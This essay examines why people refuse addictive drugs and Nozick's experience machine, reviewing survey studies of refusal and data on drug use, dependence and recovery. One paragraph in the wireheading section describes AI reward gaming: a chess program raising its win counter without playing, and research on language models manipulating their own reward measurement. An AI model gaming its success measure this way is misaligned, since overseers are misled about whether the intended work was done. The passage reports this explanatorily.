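# Why People Refuse Drugs and the Experience Machine: Learned Avoidance or Valuing Reality for Its Own Sake

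## What needs explaining when people refuse drugs and the experience machine?

The experience machine is an imaginary device that gives its user any experiences they like while their body floats in a tank. In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) used it to ask whether anything matters to people besides how their lives feel from the inside. In surveys, most people say they would refuse to plug in. Most people also never take heroin or cocaine, although they have heard that these drugs feel very good.

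People who otherwise go to some trouble for pleasure refuse both drugs and the experience machine, though both offer pleasure without the things that usually bring it, such as a friendship or a finished piece of work. If people wanted only pleasure and the absence of pain, they should readily accept at least the machine. The two refusals look alike, so a single explanation might seem to cover both. People may care about contact with the real world for its own sake, or they may have learned, from their own lives or from other people's, that taking shortcuts to pleasure makes them lose things they want.

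Nozick remarked that some people see psychoactive drugs as "mere local experience machines", while others see them as a way to reach a deeper reality. On his reading, two people could value reality equally and still disagree about taking LSD.

### Nozick's machine

Nozick's 1974 version appeared in his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Neuropsychologists stimulate your brain so that you think and feel you are writing a great novel or making a friend. You pick your experiences from a large library, and every two years you come out of the tank for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years' worth. Inside, you believe it is all actually happening. Nozick sets aside some reasons for hesitating. Other people can plug in too, so you don't need to stay outside to look after them, and readers should ignore the question of who would service the machines. He also argues that a few moments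 of distress before plugging in should not count for much compared with a lifetime of bliss.

Nozick returned to the machine in *The Examined Life* (1989) and removed the breaks from it. Once inside, you do not remember having entered, so the thought that a machine produces your pleasures cannot spoil them, and a random device can supply some uncertainty. Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machines. Nozick asks whether a life on the machine would be the best life, or tie for best, not how it compares with a life of torture. He tells readers to set aside whether anyone could build such a machine, whether they might already be in one, and whether life inside might amount to a real world of its own.

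Lorenzo Buscicchi's *The Experience Machine*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the 1974 choice as one for two years and the 1989 choice as one for life. That is not quite right, since the 1974 text also asks about plugging in for life, and the two years are only the gap between visits to the library. The gap does affect people's answers, though. When the philosopher Dan Weijers tried the 1974 version on students, 9% of those who refused gave a reason unrelated to whether the experiences are real, saying something like "getting out every two years would be depressing".

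Nozick gives three reasons for refusing:

- People want to do certain things, and not just have the experience of doing them. Sometimes they want the experience only because they want to do the thing.
- People want to be a certain sort of person. Someone who has floated in a tank for years is "an indeterminate blob", neither brave nor cowardly, and Nozick calls plugging in a kind of suicide.
- The machine limits its user to a world that human beings made up, with no actual contact with any deeper reality.

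He then tests whether these reasons cover everything by inventing more machines. A transformation machine turns you into the sort of person you would like to be, which should remove the second reason for refusing. A result machine produces in the world whatever results you would have produced. He finds these disturbing too, because the machines live our lives for us, and he suggests that perhaps we want to live our own lives in contact with reality.

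By 1989 Nozick has dropped the "perhaps" and holds that connection with reality is valuable in itself, not just as a means to more pleasure. He adds that people don't merely want the pleasant *feeling* of being connected, since the machine could supply that too. I think many readers will find that his best support doesn't depend on the machine.

Few parents, he writes, would want their children to have a happy life built on deceptions the children never detect, with critics who only pretend to admire their work and a spouse who has secret affairs. The example involves no tank or electrodes, so a dislike of strange technology can't explain the parents' reluctance. One weakness is that a reader may find it hard to believe that nobody would ever reveal the secret.

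Nozick argues against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. Buscicchi reads the argument as an inference to the best explanation: reality matters to a great many people, and the best explanation is that it is valuable. But that inference requires first showing that reality is what the refusers care about, which is a question of psychology rather than value.

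### Wireheading, reward and pleasure

Wireheading means getting reward or pleasure by acting directly on the system that produces it, instead of bringing about what normally causes it. The term goes back to experiments in the 1950s by James Olds and Peter Milner, in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through implanted wires. The computer scientist Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), treats drug use as the classic human case. He applies the term broadly, including caffeine and, in a looser sense, counterfeiting money and cheating in exams, where someone gets the token of success without doing the work.

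In artificial intelligence, "wireheading" covers programs that interfere with the measure of their own success. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagined a chess program with an internal counter of games won. If its goal is to maximize the counter, it can raise the number without playing. He compared this to the rat hitting the lever and the alcoholic taking a drink. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, define wireheading similarly, as manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing what the reward is meant to encourage.

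A euphoric drug fits these definitions easily. The experience machine fits less well because it supplies the sights, sounds and beliefs of a successful novelist, which then produce pleasure as they normally would. Yampolskiy calls getting reward through false sensory input *indirect* wireheading.

Reward and pleasure are also distinct. Suppose a woman stops at a new bakery on her way to work, and the bun is much better than she expected. Pleasure is what she feels as she eats it. Reward is the signal in her brain that changes her future behavior, in this case by making her more likely to stop there again. After a few visits, she has an estimate of how good it is to stop at the bakery. A learner's value function is the set of all such estimates. The next time she passes the bakery, she has to decide whether to stop before she has tasted anything, so she relies on her estimate. If a colleague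 tells her that the good baker has left, that estimate can drop before she eats another bun.

### Two meanings of "instrumental"

Philosophers and psychologists both use the word "instrumental", and they mean different things by it.

For philosophers it describes the role a preference plays. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes someone who wants to give their sister penicillin because they expect it to cure her pneumonia. If they became convinced that penicillin would kill her, they would fight just as hard to keep it away from her. Their preference for penicillin is instrumental because it lasts only as long as their belief about what penicillin does. Their wish for her to live is terminal, meaning they want it for its own sake. (Philosophers also say "intrinsic" or "ultimate".) A single desire can be both. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia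 of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), a father wants his child to do well partly for the child's sake and partly because he would lose sleep otherwise.

Psychologists use "instrumental learning" to mean learning from the consequences of one's actions. The term describes how a preference was acquired, which doesn't settle whether the thing is now wanted as a means or for its own sake. Mill's example in *Utilitarianism* (1863) is money, which is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles. People first want it for what it buys, but some come to want it for itself, and this desire keeps growing even as their desire for the things it could buy fades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosopher Timothy Schroeder, describes a similar process in infancy. A baby wants a full stomach and a dry bottom, and its mother's presence often comes just before both. Reward-based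 learning will then tend to make the baby want her presence for its own sake, whether or not it has noticed that she is useful.

So a preference for reality could be both learned and terminal. Showing that people learned to avoid wireheading does not by itself show that they value reality only as a means. Philosophers also dispute whether a desire with this kind of history ever becomes independent of pleasure. Mill thought the miser wants money as a part of happiness. Asking people where their preference came from may not help much, either. Yudkowsky doubts that the brain keeps a full record of how it acquired its values.

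### Four explanations

At least four things could be going on when someone refuses, and more than one of them could be true of the same person.

**Reality as a means.** The refuser believes that saying yes would make them lose other things they want. With heroin, these might be health, a job, or later pleasure. With the machine, they might fear that it will break down or that the bliss will fall short of the promise. If this is their only reason, the refusal should disappear in anyone who truly believes that saying yes has no downside, though being told so may not be enough to convince them.

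People may refuse out of habit. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) sets out the standard account, in which newly learned behaviour at first depends on the link between an action and its outcome. After long training in similar conditions, a cue can trigger the response without any thought of the outcome. This seems plausible for someone who has often refused cigarettes at parties. It is much less plausible for the experience machine, because nobody has practised refusing one. A defender of the habit explanation would have to argue that the offer of the machine is similar enough to the offer of a drug, or to a swindle, to trigger an old response.

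Nozick's explanation is that people value **reality for its own sake**. It predicts that they will keep refusing even when they are sure they would get every other good, and that they will give up at least some pleasure to stay in touch with the world. It doesn't specify whether the preference is innate, learned through reward or picked up from parents.

**People may refuse the machine for reasons unrelated to valuing reality.** They may prefer the life they have because it is the one they know (status quo bias). They may dread the electrodes, much as some people put off the dentist against their own interest. They may also feel bound to other people. One philosopher answered in a survey, "I cannot ignore my husband and son," despite Nozick's instruction to set such obligations aside.

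Buscicchi counts that last answer as a failure to follow the rules, since Nozick's question is about what is good for the person plugging in. But the answer is still evidence about what people *want*. Someone who stays out of the tank for her son's sake wants her son to be all right, and the machine can only give her the impression that he is. Her preference is about the real world, which counts against the view that people want only pleasant experiences. However, it does not support the idea that she values contact with reality for its own sake.

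Habit and terminal preference are also hard to tell apart from behavior alone, because both can persist after the original reason is gone. Psychologists test for habit by making an outcome less valuable, which they call devaluation, and seeing whether the person keeps working for it. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that if the devaluation is deficient, researchers will mistake goal-directed actions for habits. The experience machine thought experiment has a similar problem. Nozick's instructions are meant to remove every practical reason for refusing, but a reader who still worries that the machine will fail will keep refusing, and a preference for reality as a means will look like a preference for reality for its own sake.

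### How a drug differs from the machine

The four explanations need not carry the same weight in both cases, because the two offers differ in several ways.

The most obvious difference is that addictive drugs do well-known harm, which people can see in the lives of users. Nozick stipulates that the machine does no such harm, and nobody has ever met a user of it. Learning from other people's mistakes could therefore directly explain why people refuse heroin. It could explain why they refuse the machine only if they generalize from drugs and other harmful temptations to something entirely new.

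The machine deceives its user more than drugs do. It gives its user false beliefs about nearly everything, whereas someone on cocaine still knows where they are and who is in the room. Hallucinogens are a partial exception. In a variant of the thought experiment, an "experience pill" replaces the machine, and respondents accept it more readily. Buscicchi likens this pill to amphetamines or cocaine, which change how a person feels without changing how they perceive the world. The pill-taker gives up having feelings that suit their situation. Someone who objected only to being deceived could therefore consistently refuse the machine and take the pill.

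A drug can also change what its user wants. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, hold that drugs can make vulnerable people want them more without liking them more. The urges can last for years after a person stops using, according to a 2026 review, *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* This gives people a reason to refuse drugs that has little to do with reality. A man who cares about his children may turn down heroin because he doesn't want to become someone who cares more about heroin. Nozick doesn't describe the experience machine as changing its users' desires in this way, and in the 1974 version they can choose again every two years.

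Finally, people refuse real drugs, sometimes with the drug in front of them and friends urging them to take it, but they refuse the machine only in answer to a hypothetical question, and their answer has no consequences for them.

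## How many people refuse the machine, and what changes their answer?

For decades, philosophers mostly assumed that nearly everyone would refuse the machine, and few tested this. In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, Weijers (2014) listed 28 scholars who treated the thought experiment as a refutation of hedonism. In August 2012, he surveyed students in two first-year philosophy classes and two marketing classes, asking each what they would choose in one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 students who got Nozick's 1974 version, 66 (84%) chose reality.

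Refusal is less common in other groups. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) used a shorter description of the machine, and 71% of their participants turned it down. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of professional philosophers, about 77% said they would not enter and about 13% said they would. The lowest figure, 58%, comes from Weijers's 2018 talk *Experience Machine Experiments* and is based on 140 Americans he recruited and paid through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk.

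Weijers had rewritten the scenario for that survey to address the usual worries. In it, the year is 2062 and you have already tried a machine. You know that life inside is vastly more enjoyable and free of illness, and that you had no idea it was artificial while you were there. If you accept a place, it is permanent, and you will live equally long either way. He told people to assume that the machines always work and to ignore any effect on family, friends and society.

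A reader who takes all this in has few practical reasons left for refusing. The gap between 84% and 58% therefore suggests that some of the students valued reality as a means to other things, which they thought they would lose in the machine. This isn't conclusive, because students and paid online workers may differ in other ways. In *Freebie Problem*, Weijers and Nicholls (2018) deny that a "vast majority" prefer reality once the practical reasons for refusing are removed. The 58% result supports them, though it is still a majority.

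### The reasons refusers give

Weijers also asked the students to explain their choice. Among those who chose reality, 34% rejected the terms of the scenario, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down or that the bliss would disappoint. Philosophers call this imaginative resistance. Another 10% added things Nozick never mentioned, which Weijers calls overactive imagination. Some 9% disliked coming out every two years, and 12% wrote nothing informative.

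Buscicchi objects that Weijers classified "the machine seems scary or unnatural" as overactive imagination, even though one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing is that life inside is artificial. The objection seems fair for "unnatural" but less so for "scary", because a student who gave that answer may just have felt dread, which has nothing to do with valuing reality.

These reasons do not account for all the refusals. If no student falls into two categories, removing everyone who gave one of them leaves about 23 refusers and 13 accepters, still close to two to one. This comparison also favors acceptance, because it excludes refusers with bad reasons but keeps every accepter, whatever their reasons were.

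Training in philosophy doesn't seem to help people stick to the thought experiment's terms. Guido Löhr (2018) gave several versions of the machine to philosophers and laypeople. Among those who chose reality, he found some failure of imagination in 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople. One philosopher's only reason was "Gf would be sad". The philosophers were also only slightly more consistent across versions, so there is no reason to give the 77% in the PhilPapers Survey special weight. Buscicchi adds that undergraduate textbooks present refusal as the correct answer, so some philosophers may have been taught to refuse the machine.

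Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, uses an account of intuition from Woodward and Allman to explain why people can't set aside what the scenario tells them to set aside. When people meet a new situation, their brains match it with the closest past experiences, predict what would happen next, and evaluate the prediction by how similar events turned out. People notice only the resulting gut feeling. Nobody has owned a machine that could not fail, so people imagining one have to draw on their experience of machines that failed.

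On this account, people could sincerely agree that the offer is safe and still refuse it because of what they have learned about tempting offers. That would help with the main difficulty for the habit explanation, that nobody has practised refusing an experience machine. But Weijers uses the account to explain how biases get into judgments about thought experiments generally, and he has not tested whether it explains why people refuse the machine. He also warns that the reasons the students wrote down may not be what caused their choices.

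### Would you leave a machine you were already in?

If people refuse the machine because they value reality, then people who discover they are already in one should want to get out. Adam Kolber proposed this reversed version of the question in 1994, and Felipe De Brigard put it to undergraduates in a study he published in 2010. In the scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door and apologetically tells you that your brain has been plugged into an experience machine and your whole life so far has been a computer program. He then asks whether you want to be unplugged.

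De Brigard wrote four versions and gave each to about 24 students:

- When he told them nothing about their real life, 54% chose to go back to it.
- When he added that life outside was not at all like the life they had experienced so far, 41% chose reality.
- When they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison, 13% chose reality (3 students out of 24).
- When they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, 50% chose reality.

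The 13% figure has become the best-known result, but writers often cite it without mentioning the prison. Buscicchi, for example, gives it as the share of people who would leave the machine, and does not say that they would be leaving it for a maximum security prison. Most people would try to avoid such a prison whatever they think about reality, so this version of the scenario is poor evidence for anything else.

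Weijers also compares the 13% with his own 84%, though he says that the 13% comes from the prison version and acknowledges that the samples differ. De Brigard never tried Nozick's original on his students. It would be fairer to compare the 84% with the 54% who left when they knew nothing about life outside. That gap is 30 points, but the estimate is rough because the 54% comes from only 24 students, and the true share who would leave could easily be anywhere from about 35% to 72%.

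In the Monaco version, half of the students chose to stay in their virtual life. This result is the hardest to explain without some attachment to the familiar, because someone who wanted only pleasure should presumably have left for the millionaire's life, and someone who valued reality had even more reason to leave. De Brigard attributed the result to status quo bias, which would favor a familiar life whether or not it is virtual.

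Psychologists have found the same tendency in everyday choices. In one experiment that Weijers describes, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar, at random, for filling out a survey. Only about 10% accepted an offer to swap, although about half should have received the reward they liked less. In another, researchers asked two groups of electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group had expensive, reliable power and the other had cheaper, less reliable power. About 60% preferred the combination labelled as their current one, and only 6% of each group preferred the other group's.

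The reluctance here may combine two things Weijers mentions, caution about the unknown and an irrational overvaluing of what we know. Only the second is a bias. A person who keeps their present life because a new one might turn out badly is protecting other things they want, so they value reality as a means to those things.

Reversing the question doesn't remove status quo bias either, because the bias now favors the machine, as Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*. The 54% who chose to leave gave up the only life they had known for one they knew nothing about. If the bias is about equally strong in both directions, the share who would choose reality without it should lie between 54% and 84%.

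Some of the 54% may have had other motives, such as curiosity. The black jacket and sunglasses also recall *The Matrix*, a film in which machines have enslaved humanity. Buscicchi warns that this reminder could make leaving more attractive to people who don't want to be exploited but don't otherwise care whether their experiences are real.

### Losing friends and family

Basil Smith (2011) objected that De Brigard's question is not an exact reversal of Nozick's, because someone who enters Nozick's machine can at least seem to keep their friends, while someone who leaves De Brigard's has to start again among strangers. The students who chose to stay may have been attached to particular people rather than to the status quo as such.

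Weijers's own reversed scenario from 2013 has the same problem. You find out at a conference that your life has been simulated, and you take a pill to see reality, which is a little more mundane. Nearly all your friends and family are either in machines or don't exist, and after a few conversations you realize that your father is not the man you know as Dad. Weijers reports that "dramatically more people" choose a machine here than in Nozick's case. He attributes this to status quo bias, but grief would explain it equally well.

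Smith ran his own surveys of people from two countries and several settings. When he stressed that leaving meant starting life over, 71% preferred to stay in the machine, compared with 59% in De Brigard's closest version. Weijers thinks the extra emphasis may explain most of the difference. In another of Smith's versions, you return to a reality where everyone you know has been recreated for you. This removes the loss, so choosing reality no longer shows that a person would give up anything to have it.

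In his 2018 talk, Weijers tested the effect of relationships directly. He gave another 101 Americans the scenario that 58% had refused, but added that all your family and friends have accepted places in machines of their own and you will have no further contact with them anywhere. If you plug in, you will experience being with enhanced versions of them. With this addition, 32% refused.

Part of that drop probably comes from people who wanted their actual friends. The original scenario already included simulated, enhanced versions of their favorite people, so if they had cared only about how company feels, the machine would have suited them better than reality. They cared about particular people, like the woman who stayed out of the tank for her son. Someone who valued contact with reality in general could still have it after their family had gone.

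The addition changes more than that, and the survey can't separate the effects. A world without your family is lonelier, so even someone who cares only about pleasure has more reason to leave it. The life you know is already over, so status quo bias should be weaker. Everyone you trust has also chosen the machine, which some people would take as a good sign about it. Anyone who refuses shortcuts because of what they have learned from others should find that persuasive.

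This does make De Brigard's results harder to attribute to status quo bias alone. In his slides, Weijers tentatively estimates the bias at 25 points and asks whether most or all of it is really about keeping relationships.

Weijers also looked for traits that predicted people's answers. In the original scenario, each extra point on a question about feeling depressed during the past week was associated with about 42% lower odds of refusing, and each extra point of interest in virtual reality with about 37% lower odds. The depression result makes sense if people weigh pleasure against reality, since a depressed person has more to gain. The virtual reality result fits the idea that some refusers dislike the technology. But Weijers tested many variables without correcting for their number, and he calls the exercise "fishing".

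In the scenario where family and friends had already plugged in, neither trait predicted whether people would accept the machine. People who described their relationships as supportive were now more likely to accept it, presumably because they had lost the most when those close to them plugged in.

De Brigard (2025) restates the sceptical case in *Reality Doesn't Matter*. He again appeals to the reversed scenario and status quo bias, and adds that risk aversion may influence people's choices. He also points to Second Life, an online virtual world where users find meaning and fulfilment in simulated experiences.

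Second Life seems a weak parallel because its users know where they are, can log off, and spend time there with other real people. They keep most of what Weijers's respondents seem reluctant to lose. The chapter's title also goes well beyond the 2010 data, in which about half the students would have left the machine for a reality they knew nothing about.

### Choosing for a stranger

Weijers's 2014 paper presents a scenario meant to avoid favoring either reality or the machine. A stranger named Boris has just learned that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now spend the rest of his life in one or the other, and he will not remember choosing. Of 77 students asked what the best thing for Boris to do for himself would be, 55% picked the machine.

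Weijers also tested intermediate versions, which show roughly where the rise from 16% to 55% acceptance came from. Cleaning up the wording, while people still chose for themselves, added 16 percentage points. Having them choose for a stranger added 12, and giving the stranger a past divided between machine and reality added another 12. In an earlier round of the experiment, in 2011, the divided past also added 12 points, with 60% of 124 students choosing the machine when it was included and 48% of 93 when it was not.

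The divided past is the change aimed most directly at status quo bias, and it raised the share of students choosing the machine by about 12 percentage points. Choosing for a stranger may also reduce the bias, but it removes other influences too, such as the student's own fear of electrodes. Even the 12 points may overstate the bias, because the story of Boris's past also tells readers that reality has treated him badly, which is a reason to choose the machine regardless of what he is used to.

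Weijers concludes that this scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only a person's mental states matter to their well-being. But hedonists who want to describe what people care about still have a lot to explain, because 45% of the students thought Boris would be better off in reality. They thought this even though the instructions exclude family from consideration, Boris is not used to any one life, the machine will not fail, and he will enjoy it far more.

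Rowland argues that even the 55% may value reality, because they may think it is good for Boris but that a great deal of extra pleasure is better. He sees the same weighing in De Brigard's results, where 87% preferred the machine to prison but only 50% preferred it to Monaco. The students who knew nothing about their real life fit this reading less well. They were no less willing to leave the machine (54%) than the students who would return to Monaco (50%), though in groups this small the difference is a single student.

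To test his idea, Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Boris will die unless he chooses one of two new lives, so neither option keeps things as they are. Rowland gave this version to 81 people on Mechanical Turk, and 73 of them (90%) said Boris should choose reality. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

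The survey did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good, and Buscicchi thinks this severely undermines the study. Rowland has a decent reply. He had asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. Most said something about reality mattering in itself. Indifferent people should also have split about evenly between the two boxes, but the actual split was far from even.

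Buscicchi's other criticism, which he calls the freebie problem, is harder to answer. When people give up nothing by choosing reality, anyone with the slightest suspicion that it matters should choose it, just in case. So Rowland's 90% doesn't measure how much people care about reality. It does count against the view that they want reality *only* as a means, because here reality brings Boris no extra happiness and the machine carries no extra risk.

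The two Boris surveys suggest that most people give reality some weight and that about half would trade it for a large enough gain in pleasure. However, one survey sampled students and the other online workers, and both groups judged what is good for someone else. A person might think that Boris should plug in but be unwilling to do so themselves.

### Pills and pure pleasure

When Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that gives pleasant experiences, acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. Swallowing a pill is more familiar than floating in a tank, so some of the increase may come from people who were put off by the equipment. The pill also leaves perception intact, which should matter to people who value reality for its own sake. The experiment changed both at once, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

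The pill would not have cut people off from their surroundings, but 47% still refused it. Some may have wanted their feelings to suit their situation. A pill for feeling good may have reminded others of drugs, in which case learned avoidance could directly explain their refusal.

Inglis (2021) described an even more drug-like machine, which produces a constant high, like heroin, with no simulated world. She imagined a future in which every sentient being is connected to one, and only 5.3% of her participants agreed that this would be a good future to aim for. Hers was the first of these studies at a Chinese university, but it doesn't show how Chinese students would answer Nozick's question, because she changed both the machine and the question.

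Her result is weak evidence that people value reality. Someone could reject a future of unbroken bliss because it sounds boring, yet be happy with a simulated life full of novels and friendships. Buscicchi also suspects that asking about everyone at once invites a moral judgment, whereas Nozick asked what is good for one person.

### Who still chooses reality?

The share choosing reality depends heavily on which version people read:

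| Version | Who answered | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Equally happy lives, for a stranger (Rowland) | 81 online workers | 90% |
| Nozick's 1974 machine (Weijers 2014) | 79 students | 84% |
| Rewritten machine (Weijers 2018) | 140 online workers | 58% |
| Already inside, nothing known about reality (De Brigard 2010) | about 24 students | 54% |
| Already inside, Monaco outside (De Brigard 2010) | about 24 students | 50% |
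| Happier in the machine, for a stranger (Weijers 2014) | 77 students | 45% |
| Already inside, a very different life outside (De Brigard 2010) | about 24 students | 41% |
| Rewritten machine, family and friends already plugged in (Weijers 2018) | 101 online workers | 32% |
| Already inside, prison outside (De Brigard 2010) | 24 students | 13% |

Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, describes how defenders of hedonism use results like these to argue that there is no widespread intuition against hedonism, and therefore that Nozick's argument fails. Neither answer wins a majority in every version of the scenario. But if people cared only about how their lives feel, hardly anyone should choose reality when the machine is far more enjoyable and they believe it is safe. Neither status quo bias nor love of particular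 people easily explains the 32% who would stay behind without their family or friends. Some of them may have disbelieved the scenario, but it seems unlikely that all of them did.

Smith doubts that any survey can settle the matter, because people filling out a form are not in the state of mind of someone facing a real machine. Buscicchi replies that being calm helps people judge what is valuable. But Smith's worry is stronger when the question is why people refuse. Someone who chooses "reality" on a form after a lecture gives up no pleasure, and nobody knows how many of those people would refuse a real machine.

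Each of Weijers's students answered only one version, so his surveys can't show whether the people who choose reality for Boris would also leave a machine themselves. A stable third of the population might want reality almost regardless of the terms. Or most people might care about it somewhat, and each new detail might lead a different group of them to choose the machine.

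## Why do most people stay away from addictive drugs?

People refuse real drugs every day, whereas the experience machine exists only as a thought experiment. The claim that most people "stay away from drugs" combines three facts: most people never try heroin, cocaine or methamphetamine; many who try one of them never become dependent on it; and many who do become dependent eventually stop. These facts may have different causes. For example, someone who quits cocaine after five years can draw on plenty of personal experience with it, which someone who has never tried it can't do.

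### Who tries them

An estimated 331 million people used drugs other than alcohol and tobacco in 2024, according to UN News (2026), citing the latest World Drug Report from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). That is 6.2% of the world's population aged 15 to 64, up from 5.2% a decade earlier. Most, 256 million, used cannabis. About 25 million used cocaine, or roughly one person in 200 in that age group. UNODC's *List of findings* gives a figure of 0.57% for the use of opiates, which include heroin.

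In the United States, 1.7% of people aged 12 or older used cocaine in 2025, 0.9% used methamphetamine and 0.3% used illegally made fentanyl. These estimates come from the *2025 Companion Infographic Report* (2026) by SAMHSA, the federal agency for addiction and mental health. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because the survey leaves out prisoners and homeless people who are not in shelters. More people have tried these drugs at least once. Between 2015 and 2018, 11.4% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had tried cocaine and 1.3% had tried heroin, according to *Adolescents may develop some substance use disorders more quickly than young adults*, the Recovery Research Institute's summary of a study by Nora Volkow and colleagues.

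These percentages don't separate people who refused a drug from people who never had the chance to take it. Many people have never been offered heroin.

### Who becomes dependent, and who stops

*Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence* (Lopez-Quintero et al., 2011) uses a large US survey to estimate how likely users of four substances were to become dependent. Drug Policy Facts quotes its estimates for the first ten years. A companion paper, *Probability and predictors of remission from life-time nicotine, alcohol, cannabis or cocaine dependence* (2011), estimates how many dependent people eventually stop meeting the criteria for dependence.

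| Substance | Users dependent within ten years | Users ever dependent | Dependent people who eventually recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 15.6% | 67.5% | 83.7% |
| Alcohol | 11.0% | 22.7% | 90.6% |
| Cocaine | 14.8% | 20.9% | 99.2% |
| Cannabis | 5.9% | 8.9% | 97.2% |

About four in five people who try cocaine never become dependent on it. Of those who do, half recover within about five years, and an estimated 99.2% eventually recover. The 99.2% is probably too high, because it comes from a household survey, which leaves out people who have died.

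The table leaves out heroin, which is considerably worse. In Volkow's data, 30.9% of young adults who had first used heroin within the past year already had a heroin use disorder, compared with 24.8% for methamphetamine and 5.6% for cocaine.

Other estimates of the risk are higher. *Conditional probabilities of substance use disorders and associated risk factors* (2019) used a survey of 8,841 Australian adults to estimate that 50.4% of people who use stimulants, 46.6% of those who use opioids and 34.1% of those who use cannabis will develop a use disorder. These estimates are higher partly because "use disorder" is a broader category than dependence. For cannabis in the United States, *Differentiation of Therapeutic and Illicit Drug Use via Metabolite Profiling* cites a 27% lifetime risk under the current definition, three times the older figure for dependence. The percentages also depend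 on who counts as a user. *Probability and Correlates of Dependence Among Regular Users* (2016) points out that this research usually asks anyone who has ever used the drug to look back over their life, so someone who tried cocaine once counts as much as someone who took it every weekend.

Other data also show that recovery is common. Of the 30.6 million American adults who think they have had a problem with drugs or alcohol at some point, 73.0% told SAMHSA that they had recovered or were in recovery, though they decided for themselves what "recovery" meant. Many of them probably did so without much professional help. SAMHSA (2026) estimates that 84.0% of people who needed treatment in 2025 got none, and worldwide only one in 12 people with a drug use disorder is in treatment, according to UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* (2026).

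Wanting to get back in touch with reality can't be the general reason people stop using drugs, though some former users do describe it that way. Most people who become dependent on nicotine also quit eventually, and smokers are as much in touch with reality as anyone else. People who give up heroin don't usually give up all drugs, either. *Patterns and Predictors of Heroin Use, Remission, and Psychiatric Health* followed Australians with heroin dependence for 18 to 20 years. The share who were dependent on heroin fell from 97.6% to 14.5%, but at the end 83.0% had still used some other substance in the past month. They seem to have given up the drug that was ruining their lives and kept using others that did no such damage, or did it more slowly.

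### Learning from a bad experience

Some people try a drug once and stop because they didn't enjoy it. *Initial Drug Sensitivity and Vulnerability to Substance Use Disorders* (Smith and Grisel, 2026) reviews research on early reactions to alcohol, nicotine, cannabis, stimulants and opioids. In general, the more people enjoy their first experiences with a drug, the more likely they are to continue and to develop a disorder. The pattern is less clear for nicotine, since dizziness and nausea after a first cigarette predict more dependence later, perhaps because they occur in people whom nicotine affects strongly.

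The first use of an opioid can also be unpleasant. In *Dopamine D1 Receptor Gene Variation Modulates Opioid Dependence Risk*, 256 of 394 people with opioid addiction recalled their first use as uncomfortable. All of them kept using anyway, so a bad first experience doesn't protect everyone. But refusing heroin, unlike refusing Nozick's machine, doesn't necessarily mean refusing guaranteed bliss.

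The best natural experiment on bad reactions to drugs involves alcohol. The liver turns alcohol into acetaldehyde, which is toxic, and the enzyme ALDH2 then breaks the acetaldehyde down. Many people of East Asian descent inherit a version of the ALDH2 gene that makes this enzyme work poorly. After they drink a small amount of alcohol, acetaldehyde builds up and they flush and feel sick. A child randomly inherits one of the two versions from a parent who carries both, so comparing people with and without the slow version is a bit like an experiment that randomly assigns some people to feel sick when they drink.

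People with the slow version drink less and are less likely to become alcoholics, but this protection can weaken when circumstances change. Susumu Higuchi and colleagues (1994) tested Japanese alcoholics and found that the share with one copy of the slow version rose from 2.5% in 1979 to 13% in 1992. A population's genes can't change that fast, so presumably drinking had become more rewarding, or refusing a drink more awkward, and more people put up with the flush.

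Daniel Irons, Matt McGue and colleagues separated the effect of the gene from the effect of growing up in an East Asian household by studying East Asian children adopted by American families. They reported in 2012 that the gap in drinking between adoptees with and without the slow version widened from adolescence into early adulthood. This would make sense if it took people several unpleasant evenings to learn to drink less, but people also have more chances to drink as they get older.

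These drinkers are avoiding discomfort, and nothing about their behavior suggests a concern for reality. In an earlier paper (2007), Irons and colleagues also found that adoptees with the slow version were about as likely as the others to use other drugs. They had learned to avoid alcohol, but not chemical pleasure in general. This is a problem for the view that people refuse the experience machine because they have learned to avoid drugs. Cannabis resembles alcohol much more than the machine does, so if an aversion to alcohol doesn't extend to cannabis, it probably doesn't extend to the machine. A defender of the view could reply that flushing is too specific to teach a general lesson, and that watching an uncle lose his job and house to drink teaches a broader one.

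### Learning that a drug is dangerous

Most people who avoid heroin have heard about it from parents, friends, teachers and the news, but have never had a bad experience with it themselves. Monitoring the Future, which has surveyed American students since 1975, asks them which drugs they have used, how much they think people risk harming themselves by using each drug, and whether they disapprove of people who do.

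Cocaine in the late 1980s is the best-known case. In June 1986 Len Bias, a 22-year-old basketball star, died after taking cocaine, two days after the Boston Celtics drafted him. The share of high school seniors who saw great risk in trying cocaine once or twice rose from 34% in 1986 to 48% in 1987. The share who had used cocaine in the past year fell from 12.7% in 1986 to 3.1% in 1992. Reduced supply can't explain the start of this decline, because the share of seniors who said they could easily get cocaine grew until 1989.

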